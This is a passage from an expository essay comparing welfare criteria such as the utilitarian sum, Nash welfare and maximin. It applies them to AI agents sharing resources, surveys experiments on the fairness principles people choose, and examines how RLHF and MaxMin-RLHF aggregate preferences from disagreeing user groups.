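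People can also agree about the facts and differ in patience. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, an agent runs a hotel for Alice and Bob, which earns each of them $3 million a year. Expanding it would cost each $1 million once and then earn each $6 million a year. A payment next year is worth two-thirds as much as one now to Alice, and one-third as much to Bob. The paper maximises only the sum, and its formula gives these values in millions of dollars:

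| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 | 37.9 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 | 41.8 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 | 42.3 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 | 40.5 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would. The sum of their welfare is highest with a two-year delay, while Nash welfare with a disagreement point of zero is highest with a three-year delay. If the hotel instead stays as it is when they disagree, no expansion plan would benefit both, so maximizing Nash welfare means not expanding unless one pays the other. With a two-year delay, Alice gains 0.89 million and Bob loses 0.28 million, so she could pay him half a million now and both would be better off.

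Maximin rules out every expansion, because Bob always has the lower value and every expansion reduces it. But Alice and Bob receive the same money every year. His value is lower only because he discounts the future more steeply, and it's doubtful that impatience makes someone worse off in a way that deserves priority. Converting each value into a constant yearly income removes this effect. Both then have 3 without expansion, and the sum is highest with a delay of three years instead of two. Maximin still rules out expansion, but now because expanding would leave only Bob below 3.

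The agent also has to remember its plan. If it recalculated the best policy each year, it would always decide to wait two more years and would never expand. An agent without memory can do a little better by expanding with a probability of one quarter each year, but the expected sum is then 13.67, still less than 14.11.

### Disagreement about the criterion

The discussion so far assumes that one party chooses the criterion for everyone, but when separate owners build their own agents, each may choose a different one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) studies this situation, which it calls normative disagreement. Two people may each have a defensible view of what is fair, train their agents accordingly, and find after deployment that the agents can't agree.

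The agents must choose among the same four schedules, P = (1, 20, 20), Q = (4, 12, 12), R = (5, 6, 6) and S = (5, 6, 9), without side payments or lotteries. Amara's agent follows leximin and insists on S. Boris's and Carmen's agents follow the utilitarian criterion and insist on P. Every agent is trying to be fair, but if nobody gives way, the cluster stays locked and all three people get nothing, though each would have preferred any of the four schedules.

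The paper treats it as uncontroversial that a welfare criterion should select a Pareto efficient outcome and should not depend on who is who. These requirements rule out R but leave P, Q and S. Choosing among the utilitarian criterion, Nash welfare and leximin therefore means choosing among those three schedules. Amara does best under leximin and her colleagues do best under the utilitarian criterion, so they have the same stake in the choice of criterion as in the division of machine time. Applying Nash welfare to the choice of criterion would select Nash welfare, which supporters of the other two criteria have no reason to accept.

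Disagreement over which welfare criterion to use is a danger when the parties' positions are unequal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* finds that the usual criteria all select the same solution when positions are symmetrical. If the parties only need to coordinate, as when drivers choose a side of the road, they don't need a welfare criterion.

That suggests settling the criterion before anyone knows who will have the long jobs. If the three colleagues take turns having them, each finishes the most jobs on average under P, so they can all accept it. This doesn't work if Amara always has the long jobs. The paper's own remedy is an agent that can follow more than one norm, which led to more cooperation in its experiments. But if people know that an agent will accept their norms, they have a reason to insist on the one that suits them best. Owners could limit this problem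 by agreeing beforehand on a fallback, such as Q, that applies whenever their agents don't agree.

### Who is entitled to count

Every calculation above began with a list of members, and the simplest list contains only the people the agents serve. Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, come closest to this view. They ask of any agent "whom does it serve?", and want it to be as loyal to its user as a good lawyer or trustee would be. They doubt that a company can build one system that reconciles everybody's interests, and cite the continuing conflicts over social media moderation as evidence. They think wider agreement should emerge from negotiation among many loyal agents, some representing individuals and others representing communities.

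Loyalty is a good standard for an agent, but it doesn't settle whose welfare should count in a joint decision. A lawyer serves one client, while the court considers both sides. Suppose the three agents discover schedule T = (6, 20, 20), which keeps the cluster running all morning. All three principals do at least as well under T as under any other schedule, so every criterion recommends it. But Dana, who has no agent, uses the cluster in the mornings. She would finish 6 jobs under any of the original schedules and none under T. Once she is counted, the sum again selects P, Nash welfare selects Q and leximin selects S. The agents served their principals faithfully, but negotiation among them would never have revealed her loss.

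One response is to count everyone a decision affects. Someone then has to estimate the welfare of people who haven't reported it, perhaps through a public agent that represents people who have no agent of their own. Maximin is hard to apply to everyone affected if welfare means how well a person's whole life is going. Suppose running the cluster overnight adds a cent to the electricity bill of a desperately poor neighbour. The neighbour is the worst-off person affected, so maximin would keep the cluster switched off, and the same reasoning would stop anyone from running anything. A more workable version compares only what each person stands to gain or lose from the decision, which gives Dana a strong claim and the neighbour a negligible one.

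The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), also start from people's claims. They reject the view that an AI system is aligned if it does what its user intends, and the common formula that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Both leave too much open when several parties are involved, and neither explains how to justify the system's conduct to the people it affects, who may have very different values. Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI systems follow principles chosen through a fair process. Dana would then be entitled to a justification whether or not she has an agent. The choice between maximin and its rivals would be made through that process and could differ between settings.

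This is a better account of why Dana matters than one that begins with users. It also moves the difficulty to the process, which needs its own rules about who takes part and how much each voice counts. Setting those rules raises the same choice between counting people and counting groups. But people can debate and revise them openly, which is harder with a rule a developer has written into an agent.

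AI systems' own welfare also counts, if they have any. A high reward is not evidence of welfare, since a designer can multiply an agent's rewards by ten without changing its behavior. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider what would follow if some future systems had interests that matter morally. Such minds could have far stronger claims than people, either because anyone could produce them cheaply in vast numbers or because each could gain much more from a given resource. Under the utilitarian criterion, they might then be entitled to nearly everything, like Nozick's utility monster.

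Maximin would not protect people from this. If 997 digital minds join Amara, Boris and Carmen in dividing the 100 machine-hours, and everyone benefits equally from an hour, each of the thousand gets a tenth of an hour. The earlier remedy for copies, one share per principal, is no longer available because each copy would have its own claim. Whoever decides how many minds to create would largely decide how the resources are divided, whichever criterion applies.

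Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. In one of their examples, digital minds receive 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%. If those minds had made the world vastly richer, humans could still live very well on their share. A strict utilitarian would still object, because total welfare would be slightly below its maximum, but the digital minds would lose almost nothing. The compromise depends on that growth in wealth. With a fixed 100 machine-hours, 0.01% is 36 seconds, so the colleagues would have to decide how many new claimants to admit before they chose a criterion.

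## Experiments on the principles people choose

Rawls reasoned that rational people behind a veil of ignorance would protect the worst-off, while Harsanyi reasoned that they would maximise average utility. Researchers have since offered such choices to real people, usually with a few dollars at stake.

### Groups that had to agree on a rule

An early test of Rawls's predictions appeared in Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe a longer series of 98 experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the standard version, five students studied four rules for choosing a distribution of income:

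- Maximise the lowest income.
- Maximise the average income.
- Guarantee everyone a certain floor, then maximise the average.
- Limit the gap between the richest and the poorest, then maximise the average.

A group that wanted a floor or a limit had to say how high it should be.

The students had to pass a test on the rules before they could continue. They practised on sample distributions, earning $1 for every $10,000 of yearly income, and then discussed which rule the group should adopt, for about 25 minutes on average. A group adopted a rule only if all five members voted for it in a secret ballot. The experimenters then drew a distribution that fitted the rule and assigned each student at random to one of its income classes. If a group couldn't agree, the experimenters drew from all the distributions instead. The students didn't know which distributions were available, and they could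 propose rules of their own.

In one sample problem, each rule can select a different distribution. The averages below assume that the five income classes are equally large.

| Rule | Incomes selected ($ thousands) | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 32, 27, 24, 13, 12 | 12 | 21.6 |
| Highest average with a floor of 14 | 31, 24, 21, 16, 14 | 14 | 21.2 |
| Highest average with a gap of at most 15 | 28, 22, 20, 17, 13 | 13 | 20.0 |
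| Highest minimum | 21, 20, 19, 16, 15 | 15 | 18.2 |

Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, about three in four chose a floor, ten the highest average and only one the highest minimum. The pattern was similar at all four universities. Seven other groups failed to agree, all in Poland, where the experimenters had accidentally cut the discussion to five minutes.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also ran versions designed to draw attention to the worst outcome. In some, the practice problems had lower minimums and higher top incomes. In others, each student began the group decision with a credit of $40, and the rule determined how the group shared losses from it. The totals include these versions, so maximin did badly even with this encouragement.

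The students' discussions suggest why they chose as they did. Most wanted nobody to go hungry, but they also wanted people to have a reason to work and a chance to become rich. That counts against Rawls's assumption that the parties would care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum. It is weaker evidence about the choice he had in mind, because he recommended maximin only where the alternatives include outcomes a person could hardly accept, and nobody in these experiments risked more than a small payment.

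The students' arguments about work are also odd. In most of the experiments a random draw fixed everyone's income, so no rule could affect how hard anyone worked. The students seem to have chosen a rule for a real society and applied it to the game. Their reasons may therefore apply poorly to agents that divide a fixed amount of machine time and need no incentive to use it.

Groups that agreed on a floor could also differ widely in how much they would give up for the poorest. At the three North American universities, the average floor was between $10,300 and $11,300, slightly above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat as the poverty level. Every distribution in the sample problem meets a floor of $11,000, so the rule would select the one with the highest average income. A floor of $15,000 would select the same distribution as maximin. The nine Polish groups that chose a floor set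 it at $19,700 on average.

### Dividing payoffs among other people

Someone who protects the worst-off position from behind a veil of ignorance may be acting out of concern for others or to insure himself. Kameda and colleagues compared these motives in 2016. According to *Economics of the community mechanism*, their participants distributed payoffs among three other people and also chose lotteries for themselves.

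The same numbers can be used to test how people distribute outcomes among others and how they choose between lotteries. For example, a participant could give three strangers either 1, 20 and 20 or 5, 6 and 9, and could also choose between two lotteries with those same sets of prizes, each prize in a set being equally likely. People who gave strangers the distribution with the higher minimum also tended to choose lotteries with the higher minimum. Those who favoured the largest total for others preferred riskier lotteries that paid more on average.

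Participants of both kinds paid attention to the lowest payoff in both tasks. When they did, activity increased in the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region associated with taking another perspective. Kameda and colleagues conjecture that imagining oneself in another position links the two kinds of decision. The brain data fit this conjecture but don't confirm it, since one region can serve several functions. The behaviour is more informative, as it shows that concern for the worst-off was widespread but that people who looked at the minimum could still prefer a larger total.

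How much total people will give up depends on the numbers and the setting. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, describe earlier comparisons as mixed, including those by Charness and Rabin in 2002 and Engelmann and Strobel in 2004. In their own experiments, participants acted as a manager who had to choose one drink for two guests. One problem offered these four drinks:

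| Drink | Utilities of the two guests | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 4 | Smallest gap |
| Second | 5 and 8 | Maximin |
| Third | 4 and 11 | Largest sum |
| Fourth | 2 and 12 | Highest single utility |

Maximin described the choices best across many such problems. Maximising the sum also fitted them to some extent, and minimising the gap fitted them less well. Choosing the first drink would be levelling down, since both guests would be better off with the second.

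When participants learned that they would be players, their choices moved towards maximising the sum. If people chose maximin mainly to protect themselves, a personal stake should have moved their choices towards maximin. In tasks with several steps, participants applied maximin to the whole task rather than to each step, which supports Zhang and Shah's criteria for total reward over their greedy ones.

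Studies of people dividing resources among others often confound concern for the minimum with dislike of inequality, because raising the lowest payoff usually narrows the gaps too. *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?* separates the two motives statistically. Participants rejected the option with the largest total 73.2% of the time. A model combining the total with the minimum predicted their choices better than one combining the average with a penalty for variance. Their choices resemble regularised maximin with a substantial weight on the total more than strict maximin.

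The preference also appears when people distribute harm. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, 68 participants chose between harming one person heavily and spreading a larger total amount of harm over a group. They spread the harm in 59% of trials, and on average they assigned the group 68 more seconds of harm in total than the single person. The trade-offs were much less extreme than those in the philosophical examples.

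Discussion can change these preferences. Ueshima and Kameda's *Group Discussion Clarifies the Difference between Maximin and Equality Principles* found that participants became less averse to inequality after talking in groups and came to prefer the maximin allocation. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups also talked at length, yet all but one rejected maximin. Their students had money of their own at stake and could choose a floor instead, so discussion alone doesn't determine which criterion people favour.

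People's choices also depend on how the options are presented. Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, varied the percentage of people who gained or lost under different distributions and found several of the biases that psychologists have observed in risky decisions. A designer who surveys people about fairness should therefore check whether rewording the questions changes the answers.

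### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the veil to software that helps a group. They recruited 2,508 UK residents online for five studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. The fields ranged from sparse to dense, and participants expected a bonus for every tree harvested in their own field. In most of the studies, they believed the other three members were human, though computer programs controlled them.

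Participants chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the denser fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Weidinger and colleagues call the second principle prioritarian, but they describe it as maximising the minimum outcome, so it corresponds to maximin here. In one condition, participants chose behind a veil, before learning which field they had, while those in the control condition already knew their field.

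The next table gives the effect of the veil as an odds ratio. A ratio of 2.6, for example, would raise support for helping the worst-off from 50% to 72%.

| Study | People recruited | Version | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the basic task | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with avatars | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
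| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | No verbal description of the principles | No significant effect |

The best estimates come from the two large studies and suggest that the veil roughly doubles the odds or a little more. In study 5, participants saw only bar charts of the harvests, labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B", and there was no clear effect in a sample of that size. Weidinger and colleagues infer that people reason morally about principles more readily when they have words for them. The word "disadvantaged" in the verbal descriptions may instead have steered people towards one answer.

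After the harvest, participants explained their choice in their own words. In four of the five studies, those behind the veil mentioned fairness or equality more often than those who were not. In study 1, these remarks accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political orientation.

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by prompting people to think about fairness. That may be right, but their method makes fairness more likely than risk attitudes to appear connected to the choice. People gave their reasons after choosing, and "it was fair" is a natural way to describe having helped the disadvantaged. Risk attitudes were measured with a general questionnaire, which is less closely tied to the choice. Kameda and colleagues found a closer connection with risk when they compared similar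 choices. Study 4 also complicates the fairness explanation, because the veil still led people to help the worst-off when the only possible beneficiaries besides themselves were bots.

To test whether people would keep their choices, the experimenters assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The test mattered most for people whose original principle would no longer benefit them. Of these, in study 2, 66% of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that choice, compared with 30% in the control condition. Among those who had first chosen the largest harvest, only 29% kept that choice after choosing from behind the veil, and 33% did in the control condition.

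This supports Rawls's expectation that people would continue to endorse what they chose impartially, but the extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their original choice. People in the control condition had also known from the start which principle would help them, so many who chose to help the worst-off while in a poor field may simply have followed their interests both times. The gap between 66% and 30% therefore doesn't by itself show that the veil changed anyone's commitment.

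Participants could choose only between helping the worst-off and maximising the total. Weidinger and colleagues recommend offering principles that combine a guaranteed minimum with maximisation, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer did. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers add that they studied one harvesting scenario and that results may differ across regions and cultures.

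### A rule learned from votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find a redistribution rule that people would vote for. Four players received coins in each of ten rounds and decided how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. One player always received 10 coins, and the other three each received between 2 and 10, depending on the version of the game.

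The experimenters compared the learned rule with three fixed ones. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Fund divided | Rich player ends with | Each other player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 13.0 | 3.2 |
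| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of one's coins contributed | 7.5 | 5.0 |

With these contributions, all three rules leave the same total, and the liberal egalitarian rule would be the maximin choice. But the rich player would have kept 10 coins by contributing nothing. In the experiments, rich players contributed less under this rule when the others had less, which left a smaller fund for everyone. A rule that maximin favors when contributions are fixed can therefore make the worst-off worse off once people adjust their contributions to it.

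Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate earlier human players. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust a rule until it won as many of these simulated players' votes as possible, and tested the rule on new people. Each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for further rounds with money at stake.

The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. Under the most unequal starting conditions, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule. The learned rule also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, whom the experimenters had trained for about an hour and paid for each vote they won.

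The winning rule most resembled the liberal egalitarian one. It compensated players for starting with less by rewarding the share of their coins they contributed, and it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. None of the welfare criteria in the earlier sections works this way, so the votes lend some support to the objection that maximin disregards responsibility.

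A second program, trained on simulated players who cared only about their own returns, learned to pay mainly the three poorer players. It lost to the first rule, with 42.8% of the vote. Under the second program, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players suffered too. *Deep mechanism design*, a later account of this work, notes that when players start unequal, paying them in proportion to their contributions widens the gap, while equal payments discourage the richest from contributing.

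Players in this game knew how many coins they had, so they were not voting behind a veil of ignorance. Their votes closely tracked how much they had received relative to their starting coins. A winning rule therefore served most players well, but they did not necessarily think it just. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained on majority votes could sacrifice a minority. The poorer players were the majority here, so the experiment gives little reassurance about groups in which the worst-off are few.

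### From what people choose to what is right

Support for maximin varies widely between experiments, at least partly because the options differ. One group in 81 chose it in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, while most people behind the veil chose it in Weidinger et al.'s studies. Suppose someone wants each of three colleagues to finish at least four jobs and, beyond that, wants the total number of finished jobs to be as high as possible. Offered P = (1, 20, 20), Q = (4, 12, 12) and S = (5, 6, 9), where the numbers are the jobs each colleague finishes, this person chooses Q. Offered only P and S, the same person chooses S, and an experimenter would count the choice as support for maximin.

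Overall, the evidence fits a guaranteed minimum combined with concern for the total better than it fits strict maximin or the plain sum. There is much less evidence about how high the minimum should be, and the outcome of many actual cases depends on that level.

These results don't show which criterion is correct without a further premise, such as that a rule is just if people would accept it under fair conditions. Frohlich and Oppenheimer defend a version of this premise, arguing that real groups can be better than a philosopher reasoning alone at revealing what impartial people would choose, because a group brings together experiences that no one person has. They add that the choices would lose their ethical significance if the students were too alike, if their backgrounds explained what they chose, or if the group's decision didn't reflect its members' own preferences.

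The premise is plausible for some purposes. People are more likely to keep to an arrangement they have accepted, and have less reason to complain that somebody imposed it. But participants in these experiments still knew their talents, ambitions and politics. During the discussion, one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students mentioned planning to make a great deal of money after the age of fifty. A utilitarian who thinks welfare makes outcomes better, whatever people accept, can also grant every result above without changing her mind. Weidinger and colleagues make the more modest claim that such evidence can inform the moral debate without settling it.

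For agents that share a resource, the experiments support choosing the criterion before anyone knows whose jobs will be hardest to serve, and suggest including floors at stated levels among the options. Once Amara, Boris and Carmen know who has the long jobs, they would probably vote according to their positions, as the players in Koster and colleagues' game did.

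## Training one model for groups that disagree

A company that offers one language model to millions of people has to decide how the model should answer when users disagree about length, tone, politics and what it should refuse to do. Companies train the model on people's judgements of its answers and rarely name a welfare criterion, so the training method determines whose preferences prevail.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

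The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. Developers train a general language model on examples of good answers. The result is the starting model.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict these choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores. A penalty with weight λ limits how far it moves from the starting model.

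In the second step, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%.

Suppose that 90 of 100 users always prefer a long answer to a short one, and the other ten always prefer the short one. The best single fit scores the long answer 2.2 points higher, as if everyone wanted long answers but chose wrongly one time in ten. If the starting model writes both answers equally often, training makes the odds of a long answer 9^(1/λ) to 1. The short answer appears 10% of the time at λ = 1, about 1% of the time at λ = 1/2, and about once in 6,600 answers at λ = 1/4. This is the earlier formula for a lottery between two groups, with λ in place of a. The model therefore follows the lottery that maximises Nash welfare at λ = 1, and approaches the utilitarian choice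 as λ shrinks.

Another common practice favours the majority further. Halpern, Micha and colleagues report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers. If 90% of users prefer long answers and five users judge each pair, 99% of the labels will favour the long answer.

With more than two answers, the one that a narrow majority ranks first can lose. Halpern and colleagues explain that a single reward ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins against randomly drawn alternatives. Suppose there is also a layered answer, which gives a short summary and then the details. 55 users prefer the long answer, then the layered one, then the short one, while 45 prefer the layered answer, then the short one, then the long one. If all pairs are equally common, the long answer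 wins 55% of its comparisons and the layered one wins 72.5%, so the layered answer scores higher. Without the short answer, the long one would have won. Near-copies of an answer can change the scores similarly. Because a real reward model has to score every answer with the same limited set of features, it can also rank an answer below one that everybody likes less, which violates the Pareto condition.

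### Training for the group with the lowest reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replaced the single reward with one for each group of users. The developer chooses the number of groups, and the program works out who belongs to which. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeats this until the groups settle. It then trains the language model π to maximise

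minᵤ E[rᵤ] − λ × KL(π, π₀)

Here E[rᵤ] is the average score that group u's reward model gives to π's answers, and KL measures how far π has moved from the starting model π₀. In each round, the program finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts π to raise that score. This method applies ex ante maximin to groups instead of people.

For the 90 users who like long answers and the ten who like short ones, the utilities might be:

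| Answer | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 | Average over people | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 2 |
| Short | 3 | 10 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Layered | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8 |

A single reward ranks the long answer first because it wins 90% of its comparisons with either alternative. The long answer also has the highest average. Maximin selects the layered answer, which gives each of the 90 users 2 units less than the long answer does and each of the other ten 6 units more.

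Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a negative result about single rewards. They define a group's loss as the gap between its score under a model trained for that group alone and its score under the shared model. For a group that makes up a fraction η of the population, the loss from training on a single reward is at least

C × ε × (1 − η)

where ε measures how far the group's preferences differ from those of the others, and C depends on the details of training. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so with a 90 to 10 split this lower limit is nine times as high for the minority. The reason is that the single reward reproduces the average of everyone's choices. If the average is 90% for the long answer, it is 10 points away from what the majority wants and 90 points away from what the minority wants.

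The theorem, which the paper calls an impossibility result, compares a shared model with a model trained for each group alone. When groups want different answers, no shared model can match that standard for all of them, including one trained by maximin. The theorem shows that a model trained on a single reward falls furthest short for small and unusual groups, which is a reason to consider other rules but not to prefer maximin in particular.

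In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of simulated users wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Training on a single reward produced text that was positive but long, while maximin training produced text that was both positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so the same text could satisfy both groups.

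The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the results. The next table shows how often GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the original model's, first for the majority and then for the minority. The ratios compare the sizes of the groups in the data for the single reward.

| Pair of groups | Maximin | Single reward, 10:1 | Single reward, 1:1 |
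|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5%, 60.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% | 56.0%, 52.0% |
| Second | 54.5%, 56.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% |
| Third | 57.8%, 55.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |

Compared with a single reward trained on 10:1 data, maximin raised the minority's figure by about 12 points on average and the majority's by about 1.6. The majority's small gains could easily be chance, since there were only 50 test prompts. Balancing the data accounts for more than half of the minority's gain, because a single reward trained on equal numbers from both groups came within about 4 points of maximin for the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the groups as evenly split when they fitted the separate rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find a group that makes up only a tenth of the data.

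There is more evidence that a single reward model serves minority groups badly than that the proposed remedy works. On the 10:1 data for the first pair, the single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also found that averaging preferences serves minority groups badly, although it used controlled data and groups fixed in advance.

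### Social choice and consensus statements

Maximin is only one way to combine the preferences of different groups. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. Training a model on written principles raises the same questions, because people also disagree about the principles. The argument is convincing but limited. A developer who ignores these questions still answers them by default, but the theory offers many rules with different strengths, and much of the work connecting them to language models is new. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls some of these connections "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

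In an early comparison of welfare criteria, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that people with different opinions could all accept. A reward model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate statement, and a welfare criterion ranked the candidates from these predictions. The main version used the utilitarian criterion. Bakker and colleagues also tried other criteria and found no reliable difference in average or lowest agreement.

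One likely reason is that the model had already written every candidate statement to win broad agreement. If three people's predicted ratings are (6, 6, 5) for one statement and (5, 5, 4) for another, every criterion selects the first. The criterion matters more when the statement with the highest average leaves someone strongly opposed. Errors in the predicted ratings could also have hidden a difference, so the result is weak evidence that the criterion doesn't matter for divisive questions.

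### How much average welfare training can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether training on comparisons even achieves high average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users could get, on average, only half the utility that was possible.

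Their model gives each user utilities between 0 and 1. It replaces the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula with β times the difference in the user's utilities. If β is low, people choose almost at random between answers they value similarly, so their choices reveal something about how strong their preferences are. If β is very high, they always choose the answer they prefer, so a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

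Suppose β is 5. Each of the 90 users values the long answer at 0.044 and the short one at 0, while each of the ten values the short answer at 1 and the long one at 0. The 90 choose the long answer 55% of the time and the ten choose the short one 99% of the time, so overall the choices split evenly. Yet the short answer's average utility is about 2.5 times the long answer's. If the two answers swapped places in everyone's preferences, the data would look the same, so no method could use them to determine which answer is better. With many possible answers, a guess would rarely be right.

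Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. In the example, a minority with strong preferences loses by the utilitarian standard too, so maximin isn't the only reason to worry about minorities.

RLHF can do worse than this minimum. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) shows that RLHF's distortion is at most twice the minimum when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, Gölz and colleagues found cases where distortion grows exponentially with β. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, traces this growth to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model writes. The paper proves that when the two match, a version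 of RLHF that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by asking people to compare answers the model is likely to give.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion without computing a reward. It looks for a model whose answers would be preferred, on average, at least half the time over those of any other permitted model. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, not Nash welfare. The method offers little protection to minorities. If there are only two possible answers and 90% of people prefer one while 10% prefer the other, it always gives the majority's answer.

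Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured how much this can hurt a group. They used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person. For each of six overlapping groups, they divided the welfare the group would get from its best fixed mix of coffees by the welfare it received. For the group that did worst, this ratio averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 when everyone got a coffee at random. Learning from the whole population raised average welfare but left some groups worse off than a random choice did. Brodkey and colleagues reduced the ratio to 1.08 with a method that uses people's group memberships and can serve different coffees to different people. In a second test, a language model posing as different people rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The ratios were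 1.36 for Nash learning, 1.74 for a random choice and 1.07 for their method.

Maximin also requires more information than one comparison per person. If users choose the long and short answers equally often, they may all be indifferent or be split into two groups with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person are enough to distinguish such cases under certain conditions. MaxMin-RLHF likewise requires data showing which choices came from the same person, because it groups people by their choices.

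### Objections to maximin over groups

**How developers draw the groups.** The layered answer gave the ten minority users 8 units each. Suppose 8 was only the average, with eight of them getting 9.5 units each and two beginners, who can't follow the technical terms, getting 2 each. With two groups, the lowest group average is still 8. If the beginners form a third group, the lowest average is 2, and maximin may select a different answer. The program would find the beginners only if the developer asked for enough groups and included prompts on which beginners choose differently from the rest.

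One reply is to use many overlapping groups, as Brodkey and colleagues do, so that a person can count as both a beginner and a parent. Somebody still has to choose the groups, and for the coffee study they did so by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data. Halpern and colleagues instead fit a set of reward models whose combined choices match those of the population. This requires no division into groups, but it also leaves no groups for maximin to protect. Testing a trained model on groupings that played no part in its training is probably the better safeguard.

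**Small and badly measured groups.** Maximin over groups gives a group of 10 the same priority as a group of 90, and the smaller group usually provides less data. Errors matter more when a method selects the lowest estimate. If twenty groups all have a true average reward of 5, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate will be about 3.1 on average. Training would then concentrate on whichever group's estimate was lowest by chance.

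Several later methods address this problem. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) uses a representation that the groups share, so a small group's reward can be learned partly from other groups' data. *APPA* (2026) criticises MaxMin-RLHF for learning from only the worst-off group at each step. It instead gives every group some weight and adjusts the weights during training, which makes it closer to a prioritarian rule than to maximin. It claims to improve both average and worst-group results. *MPO* (2025) combines separately trained models to avoid repeated training, which it describes as unstable and resource-intensive.

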